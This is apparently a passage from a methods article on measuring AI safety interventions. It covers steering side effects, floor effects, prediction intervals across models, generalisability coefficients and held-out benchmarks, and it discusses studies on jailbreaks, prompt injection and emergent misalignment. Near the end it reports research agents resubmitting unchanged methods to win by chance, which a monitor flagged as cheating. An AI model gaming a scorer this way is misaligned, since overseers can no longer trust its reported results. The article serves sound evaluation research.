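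The refusal experiments removed refusals, as an attacker would. They show what else gets worse when someone disables a model's safeguards, but are poor evidence about the side effects of making a model more cautious. Siu and colleagues left out the opposite intervention, increasing refusals, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything.

Side effects depended on the method, the model and the behaviour. Removing refusals badly damaged Llama's judgements of everyday morality but barely affected Qwen's. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Social behaviours such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation were affected most, with losses of up to 76%. Average side effects on short reasoning tests stayed below 2%, so a team that checked only for lost capability, as is common, would have concluded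 that steering had almost no side effects.

Averages can hide side effects in another way. The political shifts ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, and the mean of those two extremes is close to zero. Siu and colleagues avoid such cancelling by squaring the changes before averaging them:

$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2}$$

Here *y*<sub>d</sub> is the score on dataset *d* before steering, and the *n* datasets are those outside the target area. The result has no sign, so an improvement in honesty counts the same as a loss, and readers also need to see the change on each dataset.

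A single overall score can also miss a change that affects only a few behaviours. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of them had clearly shifted. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two before measuring them again. This is a sensible precaution because such shifts can appear by chance. With 17 independent side-effect tests and no real effects, there is a 58% chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% threshold.

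*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a test suite that compares many more methods. It covers 23, including prompting and further training, on two sizes of Gemma-2. The target was to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and a judge scored how clearly it did so from 0 to 2. The suite can therefore show how steering affects refusals, bias and truthfulness, but not whether steering towards safe behaviour works.

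On both models, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect on the target than a written prompt also had greater side effects overall. This result depended little on how the 11 side-effect measures were weighted. It held for more than 99.8% of a million sets of weights drawn uniformly at random, and for about 90% of sets that put most of the weight on a few measures. However, rankings of the methods by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings, so a good composite score is little assurance that a method won't make the model refuse harmless requests.

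Yang and colleagues also included a placebo for steering, a direction built from the same examples but with randomly assigned labels. On the smaller model, the placebo raised the concept score by 0.001 and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.012, also on a scale of 0 to 2. The direction built with the correct labels raised the concept score by 0.314 and lowered relevance by 0.265. A placebo should steer as strongly as the real direction, since weak steering in any direction does little damage.

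Steering strength also matters when comparing real methods. Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger, so a method can seem to have few side effects just because it was tested at a low setting. A fair comparison uses settings that change the target behaviour equally.

### When a model has little room to improve

Jia and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,072 scenarios under each of two prompts. One prompt told the model it was trusted to operate independently within its normal scope. The other warned that actions outside normal operations were prohibited and that the model must attend to the safety risks of its actions. The warning lowered the rate of unsafe outcomes for most models but had little effect on the two Claude models, whose rates were already below 10%. This is a floor effect, because a rate near zero cannot fall far. A ceiling effect is the same problem with a score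 near 100%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that warnings work less well on Claude, because the answer depends on how the evaluator expresses the effect. In this invented case, three models receive the same warning:

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Fall in points | Relative fall | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 17% | 3.0 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20 | 40% | 2.3 |
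| C | 4% | 2% | 2 | 50% | 2.0 |

The odds are the number of unsafe outcomes for each safe one, so for model A they fall from 9 to 3. Model B improves most in percentage points, model C in relative terms, and model A in odds. Relative changes also depend on which outcome the evaluator counts. Model A's safe outcomes rise from 10% to 25%, a factor of 2.5, while model C's rise from 96% to 98%, a factor of 1.02. Counting safe outcomes instead of unsafe ones therefore reverses the relative ranking but doesn't change the ranking by odds.

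Percentage points are the right scale for deciding whether to use a safeguard, because they show how many unsafe outcomes it prevents per hundred tasks. For predicting the effect on a model with a different starting rate, they are a poor basis, and the change in odds often carries over better. In item response theory, a prompt that raises every model's ability equally multiplies the odds of passing a given item by the same factor, whatever the model's starting rate. Real interventions may not behave this way, so this needs to be checked. When starting rates differ, an effect that is constant on one scale usually varies on the others, so anyone claiming that an effect differs between models needs to state the scale.

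Measuring target gains and side effects on different scales can also distort the comparison between them. Siu and colleagues divide the gain on the target by the room left for improvement, which for a safety score is the same as the relative fall in failures. They measure side effects in absolute terms, then rank methods by the ratio of gains to side effects. On a bias test where a model already scores 90%, a gain of 1.5 points counts as 15%, but a side effect of 1.5 points counts as 1.5%. Ratios for bias steering reached 8.4 partly for this reason, even though successful bias steering removed less than 20% of the remaining errors.

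The comparison by Jia and colleagues also lacks a neutral prompt. Telling a model that it is trusted to act independently may make it less safe. If so, the gap between that prompt and the warning would overstate how much adding a warning would help a product that has neither. It is also unclear whether the warning made needless refusals more common, because the smaller analysis that measured them pooled both prompts. In that analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 had unsafe outcomes in 3.6% of episodes but needlessly refused or stopped in 25.9%, while GLM-5.1 had rates of 16.1% and 8.9%.

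An evaluator needs many more scenarios, or harder ones, to learn whether a warning helps a model that is already fairly safe. A fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2% is a difference of two failures in 100 scenarios, but about 21 in 1,072. The evaluator has to select harder scenarios using a run separate from the baseline. If they keep only the scenarios that the model failed in the baseline run, some of those failures will have happened by chance, and the model will do better on them next time even without the warning.

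## Estimate the average effect and how much it varies

To predict an intervention's effect on a new model, an evaluator has to estimate how much the effect varies between models as well as its average. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University, reports its effects model by model, so readers can estimate this variation. The figures below come from the version of 1 October 2026. Some differ from those in Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. For example, the gap between two formats of a bias test is 16.2 points in the post and 4.8 in the paper.

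### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. Six models from six developers answered up to 2,617 items from four benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for popular falsehoods, a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench for refusing the right requests, and a test of sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user just expressed.

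Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft, which the first copy may revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the item into sub-questions, separate calls answer them without access to the original item, and a final call combines the answers.

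Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting any data. Of 62,808 responses, 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers mistakenly collected from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro has results on only three benchmarks.

### When a small effect counts as none

Averaged over all items and models, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. All three changes are statistically significant, but with about 15,000 answers per condition, even a trivial change can be significant. In a small study, a large effect can more easily miss significance and be mistaken for no effect.

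Equivalence testing avoids both mistakes by testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The researcher first chooses a margin, here 2 points either way, which Gringras considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to see whether the data rule out a loss of at least 2 points and the other a gain of at least 2 points. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researcher treats the effect as equivalent to zero. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The intervals were −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both passed.

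They passed only on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also gives the changes for each benchmark, in points, and an asterisk here marks the ones that passed the equivalence test:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is close to zero because a large loss on BBQ cancels gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose answer was in the text, but rose slightly on those the text didn't answer. The critic was instructed to look for bias, among other faults, and may have pushed models towards "cannot be determined" even when the text was clear.

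A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the instructions. The strongest instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while the strongest instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. Accuracy therefore depends on the critic's instructions as well as on whether there is a critic.

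Giving each benchmark equal weight, instead of each item, reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.2.

Opposite effects can also cancel out across models. Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, but the share of Claude Opus 4.6's answers that resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%. On the same questions, Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models with valid results changed by less than 5 points.

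Gringras found a possible reason for the difference after seeing the results. Models that more often copied the user's politics or opinions into the sub-questions tended to become more sycophantic. Opus did this on 50% of items and Llama 4 on 26%. But DeepSeek V3.2 did it on 58% and lost only 4.2 points, and five models are too few to tell whether the explanation is right.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

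BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy questions are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most 5 of the inputs to any of the calls that answered sub-questions. The final call still received the full question, but it had to choose a letter using notes from calls that mostly hadn't seen the options.

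To find out how much this mattered, Gringras ran a version of map-reduce that included the options in every call, testing five models on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Out of 1,000 answers, 854 were safe when the models answered directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce, and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss, ranging from 91% for Opus to none for Llama 4. The new version also told the models to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

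A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, the study's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points, while one from LangChain, a commercial toolkit, lost only 4. The LangChain version includes the original question in every call. A developer whose users ask open questions therefore has little reason to expect a loss of 7.3 points from map-reduce, but anyone who runs these benchmarks through the same scaffold should see a similar loss.

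The lost options led Gringras to test the answer format directly. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

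These gaps combine the effects of format and scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice letters while a language model judged the open answers. A lenient judge could produce the three positive gaps. The earlier post argues against this, since a judge that was lenient everywhere would have raised the control scores too. But the control on facts about AI has only ten items and a 95% interval of −16 to +15 points, so it can't rule out a lenient judge. The fall on MMLU is firmer evidence against a lenient judge, but some MMLU questions didn't make sense without the options.

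The choice of format can change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in multiple-choice form (57.1%), and Opus had the best in open-ended form (75.0%). GPT-5.2's score differed by 2.9 points between the formats, and Opus's by 32.9 points.

### Other ways to analyse the same answers

Different choices in how to analyse results can lead to different conclusions. A specification curve shows how much these choices matter by repeating the analysis under every reasonable combination of them. Gringras's main curve has 18 combinations, which vary which benchmarks and models to include and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or leave them out. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, multiplying them by 0.51 to 0.73.

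This is good evidence that the map-reduce result doesn't depend on those three choices. The 18 analyses all use the same responses, so they aren't independent confirmations. They also all include responses that models gave after the scaffold dropped the options, so none could have revealed that problem. Gringras listed 29 analytic choices in advance, and the main curve covers only three of them.

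The small effects are less robust across a broader curve of 384 combinations, which varies nine choices. The multi-agent scaffold slightly lowered safety in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of these combinations.

A specification curve can also fail to reveal scoring errors. Gringras tested commercial scaffolds and found a 48-point gap between two of them on the questions about AI. The scoring program had treated the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which penalised the scaffold that produced longer responses. Correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the responses alongside their scores.

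The most awkward limitation of *Safety Under Scaffolding* is that Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, built much of the evaluation software. All models shared the same prompts and scoring code, but small decisions in such code can favour one model. For example, Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering, and scoring the last answer letter in its response instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. A similar unnoticed mismatch could still affect another model.

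Without Opus, the pooled map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer statistically significant. Leaving out Opus's scores doesn't remove its influence on how the software treats the other models, so the results need to be replicated with independently built software.

The study also departed from its registered plan by adding Mistral Large 2 and replacing the main statistical model. It used basic versions of the scaffolds, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy questions.

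### From six models to the next one

The table below gives each model's change in points, as reported in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The last four rows are calculated from those changes, treating the six models as a random sample.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
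| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Mean | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −2.9 to +1.4 | −3.9 to +2.3 | −14.6 to +0.6 |
| 95% prediction interval | −6.5 to +5.0 | −9.0 to +7.3 | −27 to +13 |

With *k* models, a mean effect *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the two intervals are

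$$m \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

For six models, *t* is 2.57, so under map-reduce the interval for the mean is −7.0 ± 7.6 and the prediction interval is −7.0 ± 20.1. The interval for the mean is a range for the average effect over all models of this kind. The prediction interval is a range for the effect on one new model, and it won't shrink much below about two standard deviations either way, however many models the evaluator tests.

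The published 95% interval for the map-reduce effect is much narrower, from −8.1 to −6.4. Gringras calculated it by resampling the test items while keeping the same six models, so it measures uncertainty in these models' average effect on similar items. That is the right interval if the models are fixed. This is also why the effect can have a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁶ for these six models while the interval for models in general just includes zero.

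The equivalence results don't extend to other models either. If the six models are a sample, the 90% intervals for the mean are −2.4 to +0.9 for ReAct and −3.2 to +1.6 for the multi-agent scaffold, and both extend beyond the 2-point margin. Under each scaffold, three of the six models changed by more than 2 points.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials whose true effects differ. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, describe the prediction interval as a region expected to contain about 95% of the true effects. The usual formula, as given in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, is

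$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here μ̂ is the estimated mean effect and τ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects. The formula uses a slightly larger *t* to allow for the uncertainty in τ̂. For map-reduce, this widens the interval to about −29 to +15.

We can also turn a prediction interval into probabilities. Under the same assumptions, map-reduce has about a one in five chance of raising the next model's score and a little over a one in three chance of lowering it by more than 10 points. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting proportions like these because readers can more easily connect them to a decision.

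The same article warns against a popular measure called *I*². This is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences rather than sampling error, so it doesn't show how large those differences are. With sampling error of roughly 1.2 points per model, *I*² is about 66% for ReAct. With ten times as many items, it would rise to about 95%, even though the true effects would vary no more than before.

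### How far to trust the prediction interval

The calculation ignores sampling error within each model. This makes little difference for map-reduce, since removing 1.2 points of sampling error would lower the standard deviation from 7.2 to about 7.1. For ReAct, the same correction would lower the standard deviation from 2.1 to about 1.7, so part of the apparent variation between models is noise.

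The calculation also assumes that effects roughly follow a bell curve. The six map-reduce effects form three pairs, near −15, −6.5 and +1. This could easily be chance, but it could also mean that models fall into different kinds and few have an effect near the average. A bell curve also has no limits, but a model like Gemini 3 Pro couldn't gain 13 points, because it already scored 89.6% directly.

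*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution in interpreting a single prediction interval, even when such intervals contain the new effect about 95% of the time on average. Individual intervals can still be far too narrow in some studies and far too wide in others. With six models, the interval is best read as a rough indication that both a serious loss and a moderate gain are possible.

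Treating the models as independent is more plausible here than in many suites, because each model comes from a different developer. But the models are not a random sample. They are large chat models from February 2026, so the interval does not apply to small models or specialised reasoning models.

Gemini has no result for the sycophancy benchmark, so its effect of +0.8 covers three benchmarks, while the other models' effects cover four. Removing the sycophancy questions from the other five models' averages makes all six comparable. Llama 4's effect then changes from +0.9 to about −3.3, because its large gain on sycophancy no longer offsets its losses elsewhere. The mean effect becomes about −8.7, with an interval of −16 to −1 and a prediction interval of −28 to +11. This strengthens the evidence for an average loss but hardly changes the forecast for a new model.

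### The generalisability coefficient

Generalisability theory, which researchers developed for human testing, estimates whether a ranking of models by their average scores would hold up on other tests of the same kind. Its main measure is the generalisability coefficient, the share of variance in the average scores that reflects stable differences between models:

$$G=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_\delta^2}$$

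Here σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' true averages over all tests of that kind, and σ²_δ is the variance from using these particular tests.

In an invented example, three models take two tests:

| Model | Refusal | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| B | 62 | 78 | 70 |
| C | 84 | 76 | 80 |

The models' averages have a variance of 100, but some of that could be due to the choice of tests. The refusal score minus the truthfulness score is +8 for A, −16 for B and +8 for C, which gives a variance of 192. That much disagreement between the tests would by itself give the averages a variance of 192/4, or 48. That leaves 52 for stable differences between the models, so *G* is 52/100, or 0.52. If every model had the same difference between its two scores, *G* would be 1. With ten tests that disagreed as much as these two, *G* would be about 0.84.

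What counts as error depends on the intended conclusion. When the aim is to rank models by their average over several benchmarks, *AI Cartography* (2026) counts as error any tendency of a model to do better on some benchmarks than others. Someone who cares only about those particular benchmarks needn't count it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* treats both benchmarks and scaffolds as samples, which gives

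$$G=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{ms}^2}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mb}^2}{n_b}+\dfrac{\sigma_{msb,e}^2}{n_s n_b}}$$

The added terms are the variances from models responding differently to scaffolds (*s*), to benchmarks (*b*), and to combinations of the two. The last term also includes the remaining noise (*e*). There were four scaffold conditions, including direct prompting, and four benchmarks. The calculation used only the five models with complete results.

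The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Stable differences between models have an estimated standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds an estimated error of about 4.5 points.

The interval is too wide to show how reliable the ranking is. *G* is the square of the correlation between models' measured and true averages. The interval corresponds to correlations from 0, which would make the ranking worthless for other tests and scaffolds, to 0.94, which would be good enough for most purposes.

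Small changes to the analysis also change the estimate a lot. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all valid results from all six models, and 0.00 before Gringras excluded the faulty records. The earlier post concluded from the 0.00 estimate that no composite safety score from these data had any reliability, although the interval for that estimate reached 0.752. The October version more carefully concludes that the data cannot support using one composite score to decide whether to deploy a model, without claiming that such a score is useless.

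The interval is wide mainly because there are so few models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that an estimate of the variance between AI systems has one fewer degree of freedom than there are systems. With five models, the upper end of the 95% interval for that variance would be more than 20 times the lower end even if an evaluator measured each model's true average perfectly, so adding items to each benchmark would not remove this uncertainty.

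More items may not raise *G* much either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent benchmarks, mostly of capability rather than safety. Across nine benchmarks, the coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models, because models' relative performance depended on the scaffold. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the lowest coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator who wants to rank models would do better to add scaffolds.

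A high coefficient can also be misleading, because it measures only whether scores are consistent, and consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 scores from language models judging short pieces of writing. The simulated judges rewarded length more than human raters did. Averaging over three judge models and four wordings of the instructions gave a coefficient of 0.93. The bias towards length helped to raise this figure because all the judges shared it.

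*G* also concerns the models' scores, so the standard deviation and prediction interval of an intervention's effect are more relevant to a claim about that intervention.

### When a pooled number is still useful

Some decisions depend on the average effect. A company that splits its traffic equally between several models can use their average effect to forecast total failures, however much the models differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* expresses the average effect as a "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine. A loss of 7.3 points means one additional unsafe answer for every 14 items that go through map-reduce. For a company using only Opus, the figure would be about 6, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no overall harm on the three benchmarks it was tested on.

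A pooled effect also predicts the effect on a new model fairly well when effects vary little between models. Suppose a safeguard raises six models' scores by 7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The prediction interval is about +3 to +11, so a developer can reasonably expect the safeguard to help. Map-reduce had an average effect of the same size, but its standard deviation was nearly five times larger.

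Pooling can also improve a ranking when each benchmark covers only part of what the evaluator wants to know. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient for ranking models from 0.44 to 0.75. But that ranking would reflect models' general performance across agent tasks, so a developer concerned about one kind of failure would still need the separate scores.

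Hierarchical models offer a compromise between one pooled effect and a separate estimate for each AI model. They assume that the individual effects come from a common distribution, then estimate its average and spread together with each effect. Estimates based on little data move towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest case, the adjusted effect is

$$\hat\theta_i = w_i\,y_i+(1-w_i)\,m,\qquad w_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

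Here *y*ᵢ is the effect measured on model *i*, *s*ᵢ is its standard error, *m* is the average effect, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects.

Suppose a developer tries map-reduce on a new model with 50 items per condition and finds a loss of 20 points, with a standard error of about 8.7 points. If τ is 7.1 and the average effect is −7, the model's own result gets a weight of 0.40, and the adjusted estimate is a loss of about 12 points. With 2,500 items, the weight would be 0.97 and the adjustment would barely change the estimate.

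The same approach can handle many levels at once, such as items within tests and models within families. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for this. The paper recommends it particularly for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 results per test, where separate estimates tend to exaggerate effects. When NIST analysed 22 models, a related method often gave narrower margins of error, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

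A hierarchical model still needs data from enough AI models to estimate how much they vary. With only six, the estimate can depend heavily on the prior, which is the range of variation the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. An analyst who expects most AI models to react alike will get a narrower prediction interval from the same data than one who doesn't, so it is worth repeating the calculation with both priors.

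## Test the intervention on benchmarks and models it was not developed on

The estimates in the previous section are reliable only if nobody chose the intervention for its scores on the same tests, but developers usually do. They try a prompt or training method on some benchmarks, look at the scores, change something and try again. By the end, the intervention may suit those benchmarks better than others, and part of its winning score may be luck. A held-out test, which plays no part in developing or selecting the intervention, guards against both problems.

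### Picking the winner inflates its score

In an invented example, a model has an even chance of passing each of 200 items, so its true score is 50%. A developer tries 150 training methods, none of which has any effect, and keeps the one with the highest score. A single score will typically be off by 3 or 4 points, but the highest of 150 will average about 59%, so the developer would report a gain of about 9 points that is due to chance.

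When methods really differ, the search does find better ones. Suppose the true gains average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Over many repetitions of the search, the average results would be:

| Methods tried | Winner's measured gain if no method works | Winner's measured gain if methods differ | Winner's true gain if methods differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
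| 50 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 150 | 9 | 17 | 10 |

Trying 150 methods is worthwhile here because the winner's true gain is 10.1 points, compared with 5 for a method picked at random. However, the winner's score overstates its true gain by 7 points. In the partial-pooling formula from the previous section, the true gains have a variance of 9 and chance adds 12.5, so only 9/21.5, or 42%, of the winner's measured 12.3-point lead over the average is real. Its true gain is therefore 5 + 0.42 × 12.3 = 10.1 points. With 2,000 items per method instead of 200, the overstatement would be about 1 point.

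Running the top-scoring method once on new items removes this bias, but some of it returns if the developer runs the top three and reports the best result. If those three methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 3 points too high. Each combination of settings also counts as a method, so someone who tries five prompt wordings at four steering strengths has tried 20 methods.

Testing on new items from the same benchmark corrects for luck, but it doesn't show whether a method works only on that benchmark's style of question. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats each benchmark as a proxy for what the developer wants, and separates testing on new examples of an old proxy from testing on new proxies. Its "mis-alignment gap" is the amount by which success on the training proxies overstates success on the whole population of proxies. A small gap is not enough to show that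 a method works, because a method that fails on every proxy also has a small gap.

A benchmark with a different name may still overlap with the training material. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies models that misbehave in unrelated areas after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. One of its test sets includes requests for malware, which is similar to the insecure code such a model was trained to write. The benchmark therefore sorts its items into 15 subjects and leaves out those that match the training data.

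### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark for each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. These included deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output.

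For each failure, the researchers chose three to five development benchmarks and a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model with it for about 30 minutes, and submit the result to a separate program for scoring. Agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the scored items, and they were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers. The program also disqualified methods that damaged general ability, but it could reliably detect only losses above roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods.

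For each benchmark *b*, the program calculated *c*<sub>b</sub>, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The agents tried to maximise *S*, the geometric mean of these shares over all *B* development benchmarks:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad S=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{B}c_b\Big)^{1/B}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of its gap. Three invented methods show how the geometric mean differs from an ordinary average:

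| Share closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 90%, 30%, 3% | 41% | 20% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

The geometric mean gives uneven gains a lower score than even gains with the same average, because doubling the share of the gap closed on any one benchmark raises *S* by the same factor. Going from 3% to 6% on the weakest benchmark raises *S* as much as going from 45% to 90% on the strongest. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting level scores zero. One method against sycophancy closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and scored 4.5% overall.

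Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three further ways. For each failure, they had hidden one more benchmark from the agents, which tested the same underlying mechanism with different material. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, had the model use tools. For power seeking and privacy, the researchers instead held back part of a development benchmark, which is an easier test. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand times.

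The next test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a situation meant to provoke the failure and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The researchers also applied each method to a second model, 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvements persisted on both the hidden benchmark and Petri.

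### Which of these results were true tests

For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the three top-ranked methods and carried forward to Petri and the larger models the one that did best on the hidden benchmark, which was not always the top-ranked one. Because they used the hidden benchmark to choose this method, it is not a true test of it, though it is still a true test of the top-ranked method.

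| Result | Part it played in choosing the method | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Development benchmarks | Agents optimised them directly | The search worked, but the gain is inflated |
| Hidden benchmark, top-ranked method | None | The method works on new material |
| Hidden benchmark, method carried forward | Decided between three finalists | The same, with a slightly inflated gain |
| Petri audits | None | The method works in a new kind of test |
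| Larger model | None, but the hidden benchmark was the same | The method works on a second model |

The study also compares the agents with 28 human researchers, and selection matters more in this comparison. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans submitted 30 ideas and could not revise them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' score upwards. Some agents deliberately exploited chance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Such resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 methods, out of 1,601, that a monitor flagged for cheating.

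For two failures, the researchers audited methods from across the ranking. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri rating of 7.5, where lower is safer. Methods near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the improvement in the audits therefore came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The small models may have had little room left to improve, or further gains on the development benchmarks may mostly reflect things Petri doesn't measure. The same pattern would appear if the top scores were partly luck, and four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

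Optimising a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, and its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap and made the model 12% worse on the same measure. The researchers then gave three teams of eight agents one jailbreak benchmark each:

| Benchmark optimised | Gap closed by the median agent's best method |
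|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69% |
| JailbreakBench | 24% |
| StrongREJECT | 79% |

Each team's winner was then tested on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimised for. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. Gains of 69% or 79% are too large to be luck, so the methods did change the models' behaviour, but mostly on one benchmark's items. Even when refusal tests rank models similarly, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, training against one may leave scores on the others almost unchanged.

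Several development benchmarks and a geometric mean are therefore sensible precautions, but Chen and colleagues tried each selected method on only two models, which is too few to show how much its effect varies. They also did not check whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

Real products need protection from all these failures at once, and fixing one can make another worse. The researchers tried to reduce ten failures together in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The average Petri rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the Opus version, the best of more than 50 attempts reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents in these runs were optimising for Petri ratings, so Petri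 was no longer a held-out test. An audit with a different tool would show how much of the improvement is specific to Petri.

### Methods that did not carry over

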